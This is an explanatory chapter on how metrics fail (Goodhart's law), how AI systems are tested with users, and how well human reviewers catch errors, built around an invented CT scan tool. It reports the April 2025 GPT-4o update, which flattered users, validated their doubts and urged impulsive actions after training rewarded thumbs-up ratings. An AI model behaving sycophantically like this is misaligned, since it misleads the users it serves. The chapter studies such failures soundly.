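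The number of chronic conditions is a stand-in too. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care. If some very sick patients gain little from a nurse's phone calls, the health systems would choose the wrong patients even with a perfect measure of illness.

In a 2020 comment for *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus want developers to work with the people a predictive algorithm is likely to affect. Those people know the history and can speak to the difficult ethical questions. They propose a rotating panel drawn from several disciplines and from the people with a stake in the result. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the comment for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

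For the CT tool, such a panel might include an emergency doctor, a radiologist, someone who has survived a bleed, and someone who waited four hours with a migraine because falsely flagged scans kept being read first. The panel could set the ratio of *M* to *F* openly, before an engineer sets it by default. It would take up people's time, and one former patient can't speak for all of them. A statistician would still have to check whether the tool's scores follow the need the panel had chosen.

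### Goodhart's law

Cost was a poor measure of Black patients' needs even before anyone tried to improve the number. A valid metric can also become invalid because people act on it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote the usual wording of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after Charles Goodhart, who made a narrower remark in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control.

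Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens. The simplest, which they call regressional, needs nothing except noise. In their model the metric *M* equals the goal *G* plus a random error:

*M* = *G* + error

Choosing the option with the highest *M* selects for lucky error as well as high *G*. Suppose a hospital tests ten CT tools on 100 bleeds each, and every tool has a true sensitivity of 90 per cent. The best of the ten will score about 94 per cent by luck alone, but a hospital that buys it should expect it to detect only about 90 per cent of bleeds.

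Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, since a Bayesian can discount the winning score in advance. Both are right in a way, because discounting gives the hospital a realistic expectation of the tool it bought, but if all ten scores are equally noisy, it doesn't change the ranking and the hospital still chooses the lucky tool.

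Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a crude detector might rank head scans by their brightest spot inside the brain. Fresh blood shows up brighter than brain tissue, so brightness is a useful sign of bleeding up to a point. But calcium is brighter still, so the scans at the top of the list would mostly show harmless calcium deposits. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

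In the causal variant, trying to raise the metric breaks its link to the need. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and then builds so many that the windmills change the wind. A teacher who alters grades raises the metric directly, without teaching students anything. A hospital could do the same by measuring how fast staff acknowledge the CT tool's alerts and then having the software acknowledge them automatically.

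Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A vendor who knows which scans a hospital will use for its trial can tune the tool to those scans. The incentive itself may also cause the problem. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British officials in India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding the snakes.

The variants often occur together. Suppose the invented hospital pays its vendor a bonus for sensitivity, and the vendor earns it the easy way, by lowering the probability at which the tool flags a scan. As false alarms pile up, radiologists act promptly on a smaller share of the correct flags. (That share is an assumption here, like every other number in the example.)

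| Cut-off | Bleeds flagged, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 | Share of correct flags acted on at once | Bleeds acted on at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 30 | 95% | 76 |
| Original | 90 | 90 | 90% | 81 |
| Loose | 95 | 285 | 80% | 76 |
| Very loose | 99 | 594 | 60% | 59 |

Sensitivity improves with each row, but the number of patients who get prompt attention rises from 76 to 81 and then drops to 59. A hospital that had tried only the first two settings would have had good reason to ask the vendor to increase sensitivity further.

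El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call this a strong Goodhart effect, because pushing the metric too far does harm, whereas in a weak one further pushing is merely useless. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the metric differs from the goal by a very large amount. If such errors are extremely rare, a very high score still mostly reflects the goal, but if their distribution has a long tail, the highest scores are likely to result from errors.

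### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices make these failures worse. They are likely to appear in a chatbot with a feedback button. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

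OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

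This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company considered it separately.

Before release, OpenAI ran the model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, though such scores can differ from results with users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing it with the existing one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Those users seemed to like the new model.

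Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in its launch process measured it. The company chose the good metrics over the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test looks like an independent check on the training, and it was only partly that. Training had rewarded answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test because of its fault. (Who bothers to click at all is a separate difficulty, which comes up again in monitoring.)

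OpenAI was judging its own work when it wrote this account, about a week after the release, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The account gives no figures for the A/B test or for the weight of the thumbs signal in training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

### Code written and software used

A metric can also record a real gain and still mislead, if the gain comes early in a long process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from the year before, when fewer people could have been using such tools without the researchers knowing, and followed their output for 30 weeks.

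The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that complete tasks on their own. Among developers who had adopted all of them, weekly commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 per cent, and releases (packaged versions sent to users) by 30 per cent. Measured in lines of code, their output rose to 17 times its earlier level.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding when it is ready. They fitted a model to the autocomplete results. If a tool multiplies the material arriving at one stage by *A*, and the human effort at that stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

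(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code then raises output at the next stage by about 43 per cent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 59 per cent. They describe the model as highly stylised. Agents that work interactively with a developer did better than the model predicts, apparently because they also help with later stages.

The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase on Apple's store, Google Play or the Chrome Web Store. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but Demirer and colleagues can't tell which.

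The study is observational, and keen developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. They found a lasting rise in commits of 23 per cent, compared with 109 per cent for interactive AI agents, so the timing of adoption probably explains only part of the effect. The release figures come from the minority of developers who had released something shortly beforehand.

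Downloads and ratings are also proxies. The study leaves out software that organisations write for internal use, and a scheduling program that twelve nurses rely on every day would never appear in an app store. Even so, a company that judged its coding tools by commits would badly overestimate how much more software its customers were getting.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to track several metrics that can conflict. In the table of cut-offs, a hospital that tracked false alarms as well as sensitivity would have seen false alarms triple between the second and third rows. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they compared the risk scores with illness as well as with cost. But somebody has to decide what to do when the metrics conflict, and people may avoid that decision by combining them into one weighted score, which then becomes the target. Manheim and Garrabrant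 note that multiple metrics follow much the same dynamics as a single one. OpenAI was already training on a mixture of signals in April 2025, and its changes to the mixture seem to have weakened the most important signal.

Outcome measures are closer to the need, but they are slow to show a change. Suppose that ten of the hospital's 100 bleed patients each month reach a surgeon too late, and that a better tool would cut this to eight. The hospital would need about 16 months of data from before the change and another 16 from after it for the improvement to reach two standard errors. It may well hire a surgeon or replace a scanner in that time, and either could account for the difference. A hospital can use outcomes to judge whether the whole arrangement works, but they are little use for spotting a bad update in the week it arrives.

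Qualitative evidence comes much sooner. OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong before the launch, and the company has since committed to blocking releases on such grounds even when A/B tests look good. But this lesson relies on hindsight, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they feel that way about every second release, always deferring to them would hold back many good updates, and staff might soon learn to ignore the testers. Testers also need some idea of what to look for, since these testers noticed the tone but missed the sycophancy.

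A developer can also withhold a metric from training and use it only as a check, though training on it could have improved the system. The check becomes less reliable if a team tries twenty versions and keeps the one that scores best on the withheld test, because the team is then selecting for that score, including the part due to luck. A withheld test also can't reveal a flaw it shares with the training target. Obermeyer and colleagues tested their cost model on patients it had never seen, and it predicted those patients' costs well. A check has to measure something different from the training target, such as the number of chronic conditions in that case or sycophancy in OpenAI's.

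That leaves scheduled revision, in which people check at fixed intervals whether the metric still serves the need. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process only after the rollback, and the invented hospital began calculating sensitivity for each scanner only after one had caused trouble. With a scheduled review, people check the metric without waiting for an accident. But each new definition makes the figures impossible to compare directly with those from earlier years, and a manager with poor figures has a motive to propose one. The hospital can limit both problems by calculating the old and new metrics side by side for a few months, though it must pay for two sets of measurements. Even a quarterly review would have come too late for the GPT-4o update, which was in full use for about three days before OpenAI began to roll it back.

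## Testing an AI system with users before release

OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update with a small group of users did not reveal the model's sycophancy because it mainly recorded whether people liked the answers and how much they used the model. The problems a user test can reveal depend on who takes part, what tasks they do and what the testers record. For the CT tool, the hospital and its vendor could use seven methods, roughly in this order.

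| Method | What goes in | What testers measure | What it misses | When it suits the CT tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation at work | Staff doing their ordinary jobs | Steps, delays, interruptions, workarounds | How the work changes once the tool arrives | Before anyone buys or builds it |
| Think-aloud usability test | A few users, a prototype, set tasks | Where people hesitate or misread the screen, and what they say they are thinking | Rare problems; normal working speed | While designers can still change the screen |
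| Simulated system | Users at a screen whose output comes from a hidden person or a script | Reactions to flags, including planned wrong ones | Whether real software would make those errors | Before the model is finished |
| Controlled experiment | Radiologists and a fixed set of old scans | Accuracy and reading time, with and without the tool | Interruptions, fatigue, real consequences | Once the model works |
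| Silent trial | Live scans, with the output hidden from the staff treating patients | Sensitivity, false alarms, lost images | Any effect on people | Once the hospital has connected the tool to its systems |
| Randomised trial | Real patients, with chance deciding when staff have the tool | Time to treatment, missed bleeds, harm | Very rare harms; other hospitals | After a good silent trial |
| Staged release | A few scanners or shifts at first, then more | Errors, overrides, complaints | What would have happened without the tool | Last |

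Researchers use these names loosely. Many controlled experiments also assign people at random, and some "randomised trials" use invented patients.

### Taking the CT tool through the stages

Observing users comes first because the tool may solve the wrong problem. Suppose a researcher sits in the reading room for three nights and notices that emergency doctors phone the radiologist about every patient who worries them. The radiologist reads those patients' scans first, regardless of their order on the worklist. A tool that reorders the worklist would then mostly help patients the doctors aren't worried about, so later tests should concentrate on those patients.

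In a think-aloud test, a radiologist works through a few scans on a prototype and says what she is thinking. If she sees no flag on an unprocessed scan and concludes that there is no bleed, the designers know they need the "not processed" label. They learn little about her usual speed, since talking probably slows her down. She may also be more careful with an observer in the room than alone on a night shift.

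In a Wizard of Oz test, designers simulate the system so that they can test an idea before they have a working model. The testers decide beforehand which flags will be wrong, so they don't have to wait for the software to make a mistake. But the plausible errors they invent may not include the ones the software will make.

In a controlled experiment, a dozen radiologists might each read 200 old scans, half with the tool and half without, then read them all again a month later with the halves swapped. Researchers can then compare each radiologist's readings of the same scans with and without the tool, and the month's gap gives the radiologists time to forget the scans. Researchers often include extra scans with bleeds to save reading time, but radiologists may look harder when they have learned to expect a bleed in half the scans than when they expect one in a tenth.

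In the silent trial, the tool runs on every new scan, but only the testers see its output. This can expose faults that tests on stored scans miss, such as images getting lost on the way to the server. However, it takes a while to measure the tool's sensitivity precisely. The invented hospital sees 100 bleeds a month, and if the tool flags 90 of them, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about 6 percentage points either way. Three months of scans would reduce that to about 3.4 points. The hospital also needs a rule for when testers should tell clinicians what the tool found, because they will eventually find a bleed that the tool flagged and the radiologist missed.

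A randomised trial is hard to design because patients share a queue. Suppose six scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. Moving the last scan to the front saves that patient 50 minutes and delays each of the other five by 10 minutes, so the total wait doesn't change. If the hospital randomly chose which scans the tool could move, the comparison group would include patients whom the tool had pushed back, which would make the tool look better than it was. The hospital could randomise whole shifts instead, but it would need a longer trial, because scans from one shift share the same staff and backlog and so provide less information than the same number of independent scans.

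A staged release might begin with one scanner on weekday afternoons, when a senior radiologist is available. The hospital should decide in advance how many missed bleeds would stop the rollout, because people find it easier to explain away a bad result if they haven't already set a limit.

### How many users are enough

Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of users, and *n* users take part independently. The chance that none of them runs into it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

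1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies* gives the chance that a test with *n* users reveals a particular problem as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that one user reveals it. Jakob Nielsen's *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000) made the formula famous. Nielsen, a usability consultant, had found with Tom Landauer that one user revealed 31 per cent of a design's problems on average across many projects. With *p* = 0.31 and *n* = 5, the formula gives 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent, which Nielsen rounds up to 85.

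For rarer problems, five users are far too few.

| Share of users affected | Chance that 5 users reveal it | Chance that 15 users reveal it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99.6% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 299 |

The last figure comes from solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or just over 298.

Nielsen recommended three tests of five users each, with a redesign after each test, because five people would not find everything and a second group shows whether the repairs worked or caused new problems. He also thought that shallow faults can hide deeper ones, since users who are stuck on a confusing label never reach the underlying structure. This is sensible advice for a website, but for a medical device, tests this small cover only the screens and labels, and larger studies are needed to find rare, dangerous mistakes.

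Another difficulty is that 31 per cent is an average, and some problems affect far more users than others. Suppose half of a tool's problems affect 60 per cent of users and the other half affect 2 per cent. The average is still 31 per cent, but five users would find about 99 per cent of the common problems and 10 per cent of the rare ones. That is 54 per cent overall, compared with the 84 per cent calculated from the average alone. *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, also from MeasuringU, therefore limits the claim to obvious problems, those that affect more than about a third of users.

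Experiments partly support this. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), 60 people took a usability test and the researcher drew random groups from them. Some groups of five had found 99 per cent of the problems and others only 55. The worst group of ten had found 80 per cent, and the worst group of twenty 95. *Why and when five test users aren’t enough* re-examines older data in which the formula predicted the number of problems well, but finds that the results could have been highly misleading about how frequent and severe those problems were.

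A test that finds no problems is weak evidence that there are none. If 20 radiologists all understand the "not processed" label, as many as 14 per cent of radiologists could still misread it, since at that rate the chance that all 20 would understand it is about 5 per cent (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The formula also gives only the chance that a problem occurs during testing, and the testers may not recognise it when it does.

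In a staged release, *n* can stand for scans instead of people. Testing for a fault that affects 1 per cent of all scans takes 299 scans, which the hypothetical hospital does in about nine days, but if the fault affects 1 per cent of bleeds, the test needs 299 bleeds, which takes three months. A one-week pilot would therefore be long enough to catch many display faults but much too short to test for a rare kind of missed bleed.

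### People, tasks and comparisons

Nielsen advises testing three or four people from each group if a product has two distinct groups of users, and three from each if it has more. For the CT tool, the groups would include radiologists, emergency doctors, and probably the trainees who cover nights. Adding more radiologists does not make up for leaving out the emergency doctors, who may read a flag as a diagnosis. According to MeasuringU, a tester who changes the users or the tasks has to start counting again.

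The choice of tasks can decide the result of a user test. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a trial in which 46 physicians each worked through 16 questions with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers left out 249 of the 2,207 available questions because the model had cited more than five passages for each, which would have taken too long to read. To check whether this could have skewed the sample towards easier or harder questions, they compared the model's accuracy on the two sets. It was 89.6 per cent on the excluded questions and 86.4 per cent on the rest, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers' invitations didn't mention that some of the model's answers would be wrong, because a warning would have made the physicians more wary.

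People in the comparison group should have whatever they would normally use. Comparing a chatbot with nothing would exaggerate its benefit, because most people with a worrying symptom can at least search the web. It also helps to test the system by itself. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians reasoned no better with a language model than with conventional resources, even though the model did well alone. Without testing the model alone, the researchers could not have known whether the model was weak or the physicians had used a good model badly.

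Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A CT detector usually gives the same score to the same images, but a version that drafts reports with a language model may word them differently each time. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) measured this variation by sending each message to the chatbot two more times. By the discovery formula, if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain message in 10 per cent of runs, three runs have a 27 per cent chance of showing it, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95 per cent. Those 29 runs still cover only one person's wording of the question, so testers need both repeated runs and a variety of people.

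### Medical advice from chatbots

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared models working alone, people using those models, and people working without them. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and participants had to say what might be wrong and what the patient should do next. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls this the largest user study of its kind.

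According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. When given the scenarios directly, they identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Then 1,298 people in Britain took part, some using one of the models and others, the control group, using their usual resources, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. Those using a model identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at identifying conditions, which people who used search engines did correctly more than 40 per cent of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

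One of the ten scenarios was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One participant told GPT-4o they had light sensitivity, a stiff neck and the sudden onset of the worst headache ever, and it correctly advised getting help at once. Another mentioned the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible". GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised resting in a dark room, so a patient who followed the advice would not get a CT scan.

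The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. People often left out important details or got them wrong, and the models mixed good and bad advice that users couldn't easily tell apart. Some people ignored a correct diagnosis. The 94.9 per cent figure therefore applies to a model that has received the whole case in a doctor's words, which almost never happens when a patient types at home.

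The result is limited because the participants were acting. Someone with the worst headache of her life might describe it more vividly than a volunteer reading a scenario, or she might be too ill to type much. The models also date from late 2024. A later model that prompted users for more details could close part of the gap, though its advice would still have to be persuasive enough for people to follow.

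OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines how urgently it tells people to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that the product underrated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and overrated that of 64.8 per cent of cases manageable at home. The researchers used written cases instead of patients, so they could not learn how real users would describe their symptoms or respond to the advice. Two randomised trials of narrower chatbots also came out in January 2026. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one for patients on their way to a specialist, and *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one that community members had helped to design.

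### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers and governments also want to know whether a model would help someone do harm. Language models score well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, which has led to fears that they could teach a beginner to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in practice with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

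All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 were randomly assigned to use models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on laboratory tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no teacher or written protocols. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

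The trial used the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in August, well into the trial.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. It does not show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds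 of success.

Less demanding measures suggest some benefit. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded with AI models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. But dropping out may depend on how the work is going, so the result for all participants is safer to rely on. The group with AI models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks estimates the improvement at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

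The written tests had probably overestimated how much the models could help beginners. Experts write the test questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong. The models frequently gave the novices incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and the novices often didn't recognize the errors. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded a picture to them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because the difficulty was in the manual technique.

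Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested beginners with mid-2025 models, and both the models and people's skill in using them have since improved. A regulator could conclude from the trial that benchmark scores don't translate directly into laboratory success, but not that a 2026 model would be equally unhelpful.

### Developers who felt faster

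METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran its best-known user trial on experienced programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. Between February and June 2025, the developers worked mostly in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

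Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24 per cent, while economists had predicted 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had shortened their tasks by 20 per cent.

The developers reported their own times rather than having them measured independently, but they did so task by task, and most tasks had a screen recording as a check. They had fixed the list of tasks before randomisation, so AI could not make them look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several, as it might in a study that counts lines of code or commits. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of the recordings and found that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share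 of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking output and sitting idle. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) mentions other randomised trials in which developers worked 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI. In the trial behind the 56 per cent figure, developers wrote a very basic web server, a task that Becker and colleagues consider unlike most programming and likely to resemble the AI's training data. METR's developers worked on large, old and complicated projects that they knew well, which left the AI less to contribute. A company can apply either result to its own staff only if their work resembles the work in that trial.

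METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part. The original developers now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it calls these figures very weak evidence of how much faster.

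Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did said that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. For example, if AI saved no time on six ten-hour tasks and halved the time for four others, it would save 20 per cent overall. If developers held back two of those four, the trial would measure a saving of only 12.5 per cent. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably discouraged participation. Its ideas for a new design include shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it.

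METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on how the question was worded, and its speed by 3. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

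Surveys like this are still useful for finding out what people do with a tool and what annoys them, but they are poor evidence of speed. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), surveys of developers' satisfaction are nonetheless the most common way of studying their productivity. Radiologists who find the CT tool reassuring might likewise report that they read scans faster when the hospital's timestamps show that they don't.

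### Time, money and volunteers

User tests take time. Bean and colleagues tested models from late 2024 and published their results in February 2026, a month after OpenAI launched a new health product. Newer models came out while Hong and colleagues were running their trial. A developer who releases an update every few weeks cannot run an eight-week laboratory study for each one.

Findings about people probably last longer than findings about models, though. Whichever model they use, patients will still leave out symptoms, and software developers will still misjudge how long a task took. An AI developer can also reuse the scenarios and scoring from a large trial in a smaller one when an update changes how the system talks to people. The smaller trial would not catch a rare fault, but it could show whether failures found in the large trial had returned.

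The money and time needed for user testing vary greatly by method. METR's first trial cost roughly 74,000 dollars in developers' pay (246 tasks of about two hours each, at 150 dollars an hour), not counting the researchers' own work. Surveys can also be expensive, although they are usually considered cheap. METR paid about 70 per cent of its survey respondents an average of 200 dollars, or some 49,000 dollars in total. Five think-aloud sessions with radiologists took a few days of work. A silent trial takes almost none of the users' time, but somebody has to establish the ground truth.

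The people who agree to take part are rarely typical. Only about 2 per cent of those METR emailed answered its survey, and its later trial lost the keenest users of AI. Even an unusual volunteer can show the designers that a label can mislead, for example by mistaking "not processed" for "no bleed". But to estimate how many radiologists in the country would make the same mistake, the designers need a sample that resembles those radiologists.

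METR's second trial also suggests that the best time for a randomised trial is before release. Once radiologists rely on the CT tool, few of them may agree to work without it, and some may think it unethical for a hospital to ask.

### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the user. The model can hold thousands of conversations overnight, with no missed sessions.

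Language models can imitate people closely for some purposes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 70 survey experiments. The correlation between its predicted effects and the real average effects was between 0.85 and 0.94. But a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects were the right size, since the correlation would be perfect even if the model had predicted every effect to be twice its true size. Predicting an average effect in a survey is also very different from predicting what one confused patient will type into a chatbot.

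Simulated users have matched people less well in comparisons closer to user testing. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had GPT-4o play a participant in a study that they also ran with 30 people. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from accurately simulating how people behave. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with people of different ages and dialects in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who carried out set requests with an AI agent. It describes the simulated users as unreliable stand-ins.

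Simulated participants can also be too accurate. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites work in which language models reproduced classic experiments on human behaviour but gave more accurate answers than people. A simulated patient like this might list every symptom in the scenario, and the test would miss the failure that Bean and colleagues observed in real conversations.

*UnexpectedParrots* itself uses simulated people for a more modest purpose, to help correct unclear questions before real people answer them. A researcher describes a population, a model invents 50 members of it, and the researcher reads their reasoning to see whether they all understood a question as intended. The CT team could similarly use simulated users to find ambiguous instructions and broken screens before taking up a radiologist's time.

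More simulated sessions won't make up for a difference between the model and real users. Suppose 1 per cent of radiologists would take a blank space on the screen to mean that the tool had found no bleed, but the simulated radiologist never would. Then *p*, the chance of seeing this mistake in one session, is zero in the simulation. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is also zero, however large *n* is.

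## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

User tests miss some faults, so organisations usually have a person check the system's output once it is in use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this safeguard is weaker than it looks. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to monitor them.

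Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including monitoring the computer. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator now has to judge whether it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

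Radiologists using the CT tool are better able to catch its errors, because they can read the scan themselves. But as the tool becomes better than they are at reading scans, their position becomes more like that of Bainbridge's operators.

### Three standards for oversight

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they describe three ways it can do this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. If the CT tool's server goes down, the radiologist has to notice, then sort and read the queue without help. Error detection is harder because the tool seems to be working normally. The radiologist has to recognise that a flag is wrong or missing and decide to overrule the tool.

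The most demanding standard is synergy, in which people and the system together do better than either would alone. To meet it, radiologists have to correct the tool's mistakes and leave its correct outputs unchanged. A hospital's radiologists could catch many errors and still fail this standard by overruling even more correct outputs.

### The error rate after review

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. The errors she fails to correct make up *e*(1 − *h*) of all outputs. She also adds new ones by spoiling a share *f* of the 1 − *e* outputs that were right. The error rate after review is therefore

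*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Take an invented system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of its errors but wrongly changes 5 per cent of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong, and she corrects 12 of them. But she also spoils 49 of the 980 correct ones. That leaves 57 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 2 to 5.7 per cent. It would lower the rate only if

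*f* < *eh* / (1 − *e*)

which here is about 1.2 per cent.

The same reviewer would improve on a weaker system. The CT tool at the invented hospital misreads 100 of every 1,000 scans, with ten missed bleeds and 90 false alarms, and she would reduce those errors to 85.

The formula assumes that she checks every output, that each output is simply right or wrong, and that whenever she changes a wrong output, her replacement is right. It applies to single outputs, so it doesn't fit an agent that works through a long series of steps. It also counts all errors equally. If one of the system's errors does *k* times as much harm as one that the reviewer introduces, review reduces total harm when

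*k* × *eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*

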